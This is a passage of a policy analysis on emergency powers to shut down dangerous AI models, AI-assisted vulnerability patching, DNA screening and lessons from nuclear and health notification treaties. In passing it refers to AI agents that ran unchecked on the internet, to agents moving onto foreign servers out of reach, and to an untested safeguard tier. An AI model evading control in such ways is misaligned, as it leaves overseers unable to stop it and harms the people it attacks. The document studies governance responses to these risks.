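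California may be the first to authorize emergency shutdowns. On November 16, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that proposes letting state officials halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and withdraw it when the immediate danger ends.

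These limits are better than the federal bill's, and California's version could apply before any harm occurs. But the state legislature has not yet enacted the proposal, and Congress could still override state rules.

### The European Union

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Its AI Office can demand documents. It can also evaluate a model, including through direct access to the model or its source code, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is following the rules or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending a formal alert.

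Under Article 93 of the act, the Commission may then request that the provider reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it from the European market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore has a clearer legal basis for removing a dangerous model than the US government had in June.

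These powers are probably too slow for an emergency that unfolds in hours. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, and the evaluation itself could take weeks. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission adopts a measure. The Commission can skip this step in urgent cases, but it would still need enough evidence to justify its request.

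Withdrawing a model from the market doesn't necessarily stop it from running. A company could stop selling a model in Europe and keep testing it in Texas, and the EU AI Act's obligations for models usually do not apply to purely internal use that affects nobody's rights. If an agent started attacking French hospitals, the most useful thing the AI Office could do would be to phone the developer.

### China

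China added AI safety to the risks that authorities should prepare for when it revised its national general emergency plan in February 2025. The country's emergency system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. Warnings have four colors, from blue to red. Higher levels of government handle more serious events.

In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a November 2025 paper, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues examine how this system could apply to advanced AI. They find that concrete mechanisms for the first two phases are still under development, and propose using frontier safety policies, which several Western developers already have, to fill the gap. A developer would decide in advance which test results require which safeguards, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their thresholds for biological risk.

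The proposal would give Chinese officials an earlier warning, but its focus is prevention and warning, so it does little to settle who would order a shutdown. Existing law partly answers that question. Regulators can suspend a generative AI service for serious violations and have foreign services blocked. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves them.

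China can therefore probably act against a domestic service faster than the other three governments can. But these powers have few independent checks, and a company would have little chance of stopping an order in court.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law specifically for shutting down advanced AI. Its AI Security Institute depends on developers to cooperate and cannot order them to do anything.

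In a severe emergency, ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for instance to close a data center. They would have to show that the situation threatened serious damage and that existing law might not be enough. The regulations would lapse after seven days without Parliament's approval, and after 30 days in any case. No government had used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. They would be of limited use against a model running on American servers.

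### Should governments have a shutdown power in advance?

Supporters argue that an emergency is a bad time to work out who is in charge. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, bases its case on this summer's incidents, including the days OpenAI's agents spent unchecked on the internet. However, OpenAI shut its models down voluntarily once it understood what was happening, and the government could not have ordered a shutdown sooner because it knew even less than the company. No developer is publicly known to have refused to stop an agent that was attacking someone.

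The only publicly reported refusal came in June, when Anthropic would not withdraw Fable, according to Sacks. That dispute was about what users might do with a model, while the Kill Switch Act mostly covers what a model does on its own. A bypass that had harmed nobody would not clearly meet any of the Act's four triggers.

Opponents doubt that the government would use the power well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says officials are very unlikely to solve a cyber intrusion quickly with such a law and far more likely to misuse it. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the law requires. The article suggests that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face breach. That seems unfair, since the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days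 before Hugging Face announced the breach and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part.

Officials could abuse this authority. In June the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This doesn't prove that the government acted in bad faith, but outsiders couldn't tell because it sent a private letter and published no evidence.

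Officials can also be wrong, and an error could do serious damage. Anthropic lost its best products for more than two weeks over a flaw it considered minor. The next mistaken order might switch off a model that hospitals and banks rely on. Requiring companies to keep an older model ready as a substitute would help, and the Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consider this.

The penalties might not work as intended either. The bill's maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for a company that earned $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day, but one that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the fine while it contested the order. The attorney general could also go to court, but that would take time.

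Critics in CyberScoop and the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) warn that a kill switch is itself dangerous because an attacker who triggered it could disable every service that depends on the model. This objection applies most strongly to a single switch in a government building, which the bill does not propose. Developers can already turn off their own models, so the main new risk would be forged orders. A company would need a secure way to verify that an urgent message came from CISA, and staff who had practiced doing so.

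A narrow shutdown power is still probably better than none, because the June order shows that officials will act without one if they are worried enough. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. The most important limit would be a short expiry date. If an order lapsed after three days unless a judge extended it, officials would have time to stop an agent but little ability to use the order to punish a company. The government should also have to give the company its evidence, at least in confidence, so that engineers know what to fix.

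Using this power would also require people who could carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. In July, an order from Washington would not have helped OpenAI's staff find where the last of their research models were running.

### What no national order reaches

The June order took effect worldwide because Anthropic controlled access to its models and had to obey American law. The US government could not have done the same to a model that a Chinese company hosts in China. At best, it could have blocked access from the United States and asked the Chinese government for help. Smaller countries have this problem with nearly every leading model, so Australia's prime minister could complain to OpenAI but had no practical way to switch off its agents.

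Hardware abroad is also beyond officials' direct control. If an agent moved to rented computers in another country, officials would need the cooperation of that country's government or of the company that owned the computers. Formal requests for legal assistance often take months. Breaking into the computers would be quicker, but the other government might reasonably treat that as an attack.

No order can recall model weights once they are published, even in the developer's own country. The California report says models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

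## What can be done once a dangerous capability has spread?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can withdraw weights that other people have already copied. Governments then have to work on the other things an attack needs: a weak target, materials and a person willing to carry it out. For cyberattacks, this mostly means fixing software flaws before attackers find them. For biological attacks, it means controlling who can buy synthetic DNA and preparing to stop an outbreak.

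### The defenders' head start

The strongest models are closed at first, and open-weight models take some months to catch up. During those months, a developer can let defenders use its model to find flaws that attackers cannot yet find as easily.

Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The company announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release the model to the public but would give it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organizations that maintain important software. By July the project had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

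OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, offers approved defenders two levels of access, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). One removes some of the filters that block security work, and the other provides models trained for that work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%.

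These programs also create a new way for the capability to leak. In October, Anthropic reorganized its access into three levels and tested them on simulated attacks. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the lowest level blocked 46 of 50 attempts. The middle level, for organizations that test their own defenses, blocked none, and the model succeeded as often as it did without safeguards. Anyone who stole a middle-level account would therefore have a nearly unrestricted model, at least until Anthropic noticed. OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to use hardware security keys since September, which makes accounts harder to steal.

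The head start is also uneven. Regional hospitals and town utilities can apply for Anthropic's lowest level, but they mostly run other companies' software and have to wait for those companies to fix it. Glasswing included no Chinese institution. Some fixes go to paying customers first. IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 flaws in widely used Java software through a program for businesses, and Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that everyone else has to wait for the public version.

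### What the programs found and fixed

The programs have found flaws much faster than anyone has fixed them. The figures in the table are not directly comparable because they cover different kinds of software and count different things.

| Program | Found | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, May 22 | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic, October | About 135,000 flaws of all severities | Over 9,300 |
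| Anthropic's public ledger, November 2 | 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were public | 217 |
| OpenAI's Codex Security, June | Total not given | Over 70,000 according to human reviewers, over 500,000 according to automatic checks |
| OpenAI's Linux scan, after ten days in October | 948 flaws | 61 |

Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a bottleneck in checking and patching software flaws. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. People then had to check that each one was real, report it and wait for the project's maintainers to write a patch. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

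Anthropic adds that in May most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, so it expected more patches to follow. More did, but probably too few. The October total, which comes from 33 organizations according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, implies that about 7% of the flaws had been fixed. The true share is likely higher, because fewer than half of the surveyed partners reported how many flaws they had patched.

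VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, found that Anthropic's ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes, and calls this a staggering failure. That seems too strong, since maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about, and the ledger is incomplete. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* reports that in September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202. But even if the ledger missed half of all fixes, maintainers would have fixed only about 6% of the public findings.

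Some of the findings are also less serious than they look. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used by a vast number of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. In the spring, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust its numbers without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but doing so makes its claims difficult to check.

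Criminals have rarely used these flaws so far. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. This is reassuring about the flaws that defenders found first, but it is weaker evidence of what will happen when attackers have a comparable model and can look for flaws in any target they choose.

Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with its Claude Security tool. Open-source projects often rely on a few volunteers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research showing that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. OpenAI now pays security researchers to filter out false and duplicate reports before they reach maintainers and to help with patches. In August, Anthropic announced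 a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

Governments could usefully pay for more work on reviewing and patching software flaws. Finding flaws is already cheap, and more money for it would mostly add to the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed. An AI system's scan of Linux cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. The system also drafted a patch for every flaw, but security researchers review each patch before it goes to the Linux maintainers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that after ten days, 61 flaws had been patched and another 43 had patches waiting.

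### How long a patch takes to reach users

A patch protects people only once they install it, and it often has to pass through several organizations before they can. In mid-October, developers fixed a severe flaw in the central code of Linux, but Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) found that two major versions of Linux were still listed as vulnerable on October 31, so their users could not yet install the official patch.

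Many organizations take months to install a patch after it becomes available. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations needed about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and that 8% remained open after a year. Some of the delay is reasonable, because a power company can't restart its control systems at any time and a hospital has to check that an update won't break its equipment.

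Warnings help operators decide what to fix first. CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are already using and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. But CISA adds a flaw only after someone has noticed an attack that uses it. If a closed model finds a serious flaw in power-grid software, officials should warn grid operators privately before any attack and tell them what to do if there is no patch yet, such as disconnecting the affected equipment from the internet.

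### A worked timeline

Suppose a closed model becomes able to find and exploit a flaw that affects 10,000 systems. The assumptions below are illustrative, but the last two are close to published figures.

- **Access:** Defenders get the model in month 0, when the capability first appears.
- **Repair:** They find the flaw, report it and have a patch ready by the end of month 2.
- **Installation:** Half of the remaining unpatched systems install the patch every two months.
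- **Spread:** An open-weight model with the same capability appears at the end of month 6.

By then users have had four months to install the patch, so 2,500 systems are still exposed. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Systems exposed when the open-weight model appears |
|---|---|
| None | 2,500 |
| Open-weight model appears in month 4 | 5,000 |
| Open-weight model appears in month 7 | About 1,800 |
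| Patch is ready only in month 5 | About 7,100 |
| Half of the remaining systems install the patch every month | About 600 |
| Defenders get no early access | 10,000 |

Preparing the patch a month sooner protects as many systems as delaying the open-weight model by a month, because both give users one more month to install the patch. Faster installation helps even more, since cutting the installation time from two months to one protects as many systems as delaying the model by four months. Governments can set installation deadlines for their own hospitals and power companies, whereas they can't reliably delay a foreign developer's release.

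The example is optimistic in some ways. It assumes that defenders found and fixed the flaw. If they had missed it, all 10,000 systems would be exposed. Patch installation also slows over time. The example's rate would leave fewer than 2% of systems unpatched after a year, but Verizon found 8%. Attackers can also use a published patch to locate the flaw, so the danger starts to rise in month 2. However, attackers may not target every exposed system, and a company with good monitoring may stop an intruder who gets in.

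### Screening DNA orders

Biology has no equivalent of a software patch, so controls on materials matter more. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to the customer's sequence. Someone trying to build a dangerous virus or toxin might order some of the DNA this way.

A company that screens its orders uses software to compare each sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any close match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. It can then refuse the order and alert the authorities. The customer check is the more useful of the two when a sequence is ambiguous, because many harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones and a vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to order parts of a real pathogen.

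Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. The usual estimate is that they account for about 80% of the market. Companies outside the consortium don't have to screen unless the law requires it. Some laboratories also now have machines that make DNA on site, and these need built-in screening.

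The law has been slow to require any of this:

- **United States:** The federal government has worked through research funding. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A bill introduced in early 2026 by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make suppliers themselves legally responsible for screening.
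- **European Union:** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory. It needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments.
- **United Kingdom:** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but following it is voluntary.

The American approach leaves a gap because it applies only to federally funded work, which a terrorist is unlikely to be doing. A duty on suppliers would cover every customer.

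Screening software also has to keep up with AI. A study led by Microsoft researchers, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested four screening programs on sequences for tens of thousands of altered versions of harmful proteins, designed on a computer with AI tools. Some programs missed many of them. The researchers alerted the software's makers and worked with them on improvements, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work.

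The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed ones would have been harmful. The remaining 3% is still a good reason to check customers as well as sequences. The study also sets an encouraging example for handling such discoveries. The team kept its finding confidential for months while the software's makers worked on fixes, and a biosecurity organization now decides who may see the most sensitive data.

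### Detecting and treating an outbreak

If prevention fails, the first task is to detect the outbreak. Doctors report unusual illnesses, and some health agencies also test wastewater and samples from airline passengers, which can reveal an infection before many people seek treatment. Early detection is valuable because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak three weeks sooner means one-eighth as many people are infected when the response begins.

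Health agencies can isolate patients and trace their contacts before knowing whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. These measures are worth taking in either case, and most of the preparation is useful even if nobody ever attempts a biological attack.

Stockpiled vaccines and drugs can help on the first day, but only against dangers that planners foresaw. The United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population and large supplies of antibiotics against anthrax. Neither would help much against a new virus. Masks, protective clothing and better ventilation work against many airborne diseases, so they are a better investment if AI makes it harder to predict which pathogen an attacker would use.

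A vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine won approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days by doing as much development and testing as possible beforehand. In August 2025, however, the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus. Officials questioned how well these vaccines work against respiratory infections. Even if they were right about some of the projects, the country now has fewer ways to produce a vaccine quickly.

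Even a hundred days is a long time to wait for a vaccine in an exponential outbreak. Governments would have to rely on tests, masks and restrictions on contact in the meantime, and they would need factories ready to mass-produce the vaccine once it was approved.

### Acting against users

Governments can also pursue the people who misuse a capability, as they did with the ransomware gang LockBit. In February 2024 police from ten countries seized its servers, and in May the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia imposed sanctions on its Russian leader, which made it legally risky for victims to pay him. The gang had a new website within days of the seizure, but it never fully recovered. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, estimated that total ransomware payments fell by 35% that year, although other causes probably contributed.

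Sanctions work on people who want money and need somewhere to spend it. They would do little to deter someone who wanted to cause mass deaths. Arrests require cooperation from the country where the attackers live, and Russia does not extradite its citizens.

AI companies can act faster than police by closing accounts. When Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in 2025, it banned accounts as it identified them over about ten days, warned victims, and contacted the authorities. But a banned user can move to another company or to an open-weight model. The criminal agent that Symantec studied ran on other people's AI models, so closing those accounts would have stopped the agent for a while but also cut off some of its victims.

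Developers can make bans more effective by warning one another. In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan proposes that American and Chinese agencies and industry groups share information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts, patterns in their behavior and their likely aims. This could reveal a group that uses an American model for one part of an attack and a Chinese model for another. Chan notes that the two governments have previously shared limited information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

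Such sharing could easily be abused. Prompts may contain personal information or trade secrets, and a government might label a dissident a threat to find out what he had been asking. Starting with malicious code and technical traces of attacks would be safer, because they help defenders and reveal less about individuals.

### Should developers keep publishing weights?

The main argument against publishing the most capable models is that publication cannot be undone. Somani and colleagues add that open models make dangers harder to detect, because people can use and alter the models with little oversight.

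Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need them too. Hugging Face investigated the July attack with a Chinese open-weight model because commercial models refused to help. A defender with an open-weight model can examine stolen files without sending them to another company, and no foreign government or developer can cut off the defender's access. The June suspension made this argument much more persuasive because security teams lost access to Anthropic's best models overnight. Openness also helps countries and companies that were not invited to join Glasswing.

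Neither the US nor China seems willing to restrict open weights in general. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all of China's models are open and that US policy encourages open American models. They warn that China would see American pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. They would rather the two countries worked together to make open models safer, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem.

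The case for publishing is stronger in cyber than in biology. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix the same flaws it would help attackers exploit, so open access might make everyone safer in the long run. Most of the danger comes in the months before people install the patches, which favors delaying the release of an unusually capable model over banning it. In the worked timeline, each extra month of delay reduces the number of exposed systems by about 29%, and defenders could use a hosted version in the meantime.

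A delay achieves much less in biology than in cyber, because human bodies can't be patched like software. A country might use six months to buy masks, but not to develop vaccines against every pathogen that a model might help someone make. A better option is for developers to remove dangerous material from the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper by EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute, found that this made a model much harder to retrain for dangerous biology, with little loss of general ability. But the model could still use such information if someone supplied it. The same method is much less promising for cyber, because the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

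### Where one gap defeats everyone

Many of these measures work even if only one country adopts them. A country that patches its hospitals' software, tests its wastewater and stores masks is safer whatever its neighbors do. Governments should not wait for an international agreement to start.

An attacker can get around DNA screening by finding one supplier that doesn't screen. If the United States and the EU had strict rules and a company elsewhere shipped to anyone, the rules would mainly inconvenience honest laboratories. Governments therefore need a common minimum standard and could refuse imports from suppliers that do not meet it. Suppliers also need a lawful way to warn each other about suspicious customers, so that a customer refused by one company cannot order from another.

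Limits on open-weight releases have the same weakness. If American developers delayed a model for six months and a Chinese developer published an equally capable one in the second month, defenders would lose most of the extra time they expected. Chan proposes common safety guidelines for hosted models to close the same kind of gap. Police cooperation can be useful even if some countries don't take part, but a gang that finds one country where it is safe from arrest can keep attacking all the others.

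Governments would also gain from coordinating how they release patches, because American and Chinese companies use much of the same open-source software. This is hard to arrange because neither country will readily give the other a list of unpatched flaws. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and Western analysts suspect that its intelligence services use some of them. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own spying. The two countries could still agree to warn each other's hospitals and power companies as soon as a patch becomes public, which is also when attackers can start studying it.

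## What can be learned from nuclear, naval and public-health agreements?

If the United States and China promised to warn each other, there would be precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union made such promises repeatedly while they aimed nuclear weapons at each other, and most countries have agreed to report nuclear accidents and dangerous outbreaks. These agreements mostly depend on one or two short clauses.

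| Agreement | What triggers it | Who contacts whom | Deadline | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 | An "emergency", undefined | One leader to the other | Prompt delivery once someone sends a message | Any duty to call or answer |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | An unexplained nuclear incident or warning signal that could lead to war | Each government to the other | Immediately | Any way to check |
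| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Dangerous encounters and planned hazardous actions | Navies, through attachés | 3 to 5 days' notice of planned actions | Limits on forces |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | A nuclear accident that may affect another country | The government to affected countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | "Forthwith" | Weapons accidents, penalties |
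| Assistance convention, 1986 | A country's request for help | That country to others or the IAEA | A prompt answer | Any duty to help |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Two "yes" answers to four questions, or one of four diseases | A national office to the World Health Organization (WHO) | 24 hours after assessment | Penalties |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A suspected violation | Members to one another or the UN Security Council | None | Inspections |
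| Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | None, since the duty is permanent | Each government to a UN committee | First report within six months | A common standard |

### Calls between rivals

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed the American and Soviet governments that they badly needed a fast, direct line. Eight months later they signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (FAS, 1963), which is mostly about equipment. Each government has to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither leader has to send or answer one.

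American negotiators thought it neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation suitable for using the hotline, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The United States used the hotline during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet in the Mediterranean. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* reports that President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn President Putin against using hackers to disrupt the US election.

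An open-ended trigger works for two leaders who will both recognize a nuclear crisis, but it is little help to a mid-level official who has just heard that an American company's AI agent is inside a foreign network and must decide whether to alert anyone.

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) requires the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized incident, or "any other unexplained incident", that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must try to make it harmless. Each side must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. The requirement to report unexplained incidents is the most useful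 part for AI, because a government that had to establish the cause first would often notify others too late.

The weakness is that each government judges for itself whether an event could lead to war. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. The Soviet government arguably should have told the United States, but there is no public sign that it did, and the incident became public only in the 1990s.

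Since 1988 the two countries have also run Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which mostly exchange routine notices under arms-control treaties. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), staff test the line with human contact every two hours and can send messages that no treaty requires. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to measure how much the centers have reduced the danger of war, but the tests do show each side that the line works and that someone will answer.

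The 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities comes closest to the case of a stray AI agent. According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), if one side's forces detect harmful interference with their command networks, they may tell the other side. If the other side finds that its own activities are the cause, it must quickly stop them. Neither side has to prove intent or admit fault first. A government that wanted to keep interfering could claim it had found nothing, but most governments would want to stop a stray agent.

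The same source also covers the Vienna Document, a set of military commitments among European, Central Asian and North American states. A government that asks about unusual military activity is entitled to an answer within 48 hours. On February 11, 2022, Ukraine asked Russia about the troops near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer and invaded 13 days later. The procedure couldn't prevent a deliberate attack, but Russia's failure to answer was a warning.

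### The naval agreement, and the trouble with copying it

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships sometimes bumped into each other, and aircraft made threatening passes. The Incidents at Sea agreement forbids mock attacks, requires ships spying on others to keep a safe distance, and requires both navies to meet every year to review what went wrong. FAS points out that it does not limit either fleet's size or weapons. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, writes that naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate it because they kept the talks practical and away from political attention.

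John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". He gave no figures and was judging an agreement his own navy ran, but he pointed to specific results. One pattern of Soviet harassment stopped after the Americans raised it at an annual meeting, and the US Navy changed how its planes approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

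The annual review also went ahead in 1980, when relations were poor. In April, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County six times in eight days, then twice more. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) reports that American officials considered postponing the May review in Moscow. A legal adviser objected that the review was the place to complain about violations. The delegation went but skipped the lavish entertainment outside the capital. The two navies were still meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

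China has more often cut off military contacts in protest. China and the United States signed an agreement on military maritime consultations in January 1998. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the US ambassador's calls went unanswered for hours. In August 2022 China canceled the maritime talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China agreed to resume military talks only in November 2023.

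These calls failed because China had reasons not to answer, not because of technical faults. Some Chinese experts feared that safer encounters would encourage American ships and planes to come closer. China might be more willing to answer on an AI channel, because an uncontrolled agent could threaten it too. But it could also suspend that channel, as it has other contacts, the next time it wants to show anger.

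UNCLOS Debate's *Five reasons why INCSEA agreements with China would be a bad idea* raises other objections to a naval agreement modelled on the US-Soviet one. It argues that an agreement would flatter a navy without global reach, an objection that is weaker now that China has more warships than any other country. It also points out that the United States and China interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways. A similar problem arises with AI, because the two countries have not yet agreed on what counts as an AI incident, whereas American and Soviet captains agreed on what a collision was.

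In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent dialogue to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. They draw on the 1998 U.S.-China maritime mechanism, which they think shows that such talks last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The cancellation of the maritime talks in 2022 counts against this argument, although an interrupted dialogue can still leave behind agreed definitions and a list of people to call.

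### Telling the neighbors

Reactor number four at Chernobyl exploded early on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, workers at a nuclear plant in Sweden, over 1,000 kilometers away, noticed unexpected radioactivity. Swedish officials asked the Soviet government about it, and that evening the Soviets admitted there had been an accident.

Governments adopted two conventions in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a government to report an accident if radioactive material may cross the border and could affect another country's safety. The first notice covers only what happened, when and, where appropriate, the exact location. Further details follow as they become available, including the "assumed or established cause", so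 a government can report a suspected cause before confirming it. Each country must keep a contact point available at all times.

The duty also covers accidents at private companies under the government's jurisdiction. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which governments may report if they choose. Any similar agreement on AI would probably exempt military systems.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, but it cannot force a government to admit an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, but the Russian government denied responsibility and no country reported an accident. The levels were harmless in most of Europe, so Russia might have argued that it had nothing to report.

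The other convention, the Centre for International Law's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), lets a country ask for help no matter where the accident began. Members list experts and equipment beforehand, as far as they can. The country that asks stays in charge, and both sides must protect confidential information. Unless the countries agree otherwise, the country receiving help can't sue the helpers for damage they cause, except for willful misconduct, and it handles other people's claims against them. Countries can opt out of these protections when they join.

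These provisions would be useful in an AI emergency. Suppose an unknown agent is inside a Brazilian bank, and engineers at an American developer know how to stop it. They may hesitate to touch the bank's servers if a mistake could get them sued in Brazil. A government would also be more willing to let foreign engineers in if it had already agreed what they could see and who would supervise them.

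### The four health questions

The health regulations contain the most practical trigger of all these agreements. Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), officials who learn of an unusual outbreak ask four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

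If any two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO. It must always report smallpox, SARS, a new type of human influenza or polio caused by wild virus. Officials do not need to know the cause of an outbreak to answer the questions. If fewer than two answers are yes, they should go through the questions again when they learn more. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* lets officials discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO while they wait for laboratory confirmation.

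The 24-hour deadline starts only once officials have assessed the event. India, New Zealand and the United States were among the countries that proposed a 48-hour limit on the assessment itself, according to WHO's (2023) compilation of proposals. The notification article that governments adopted in 2024 has no such limit. Countries are expected elsewhere in the regulations to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but an official who doesn't want to know the result can still delay the assessment.

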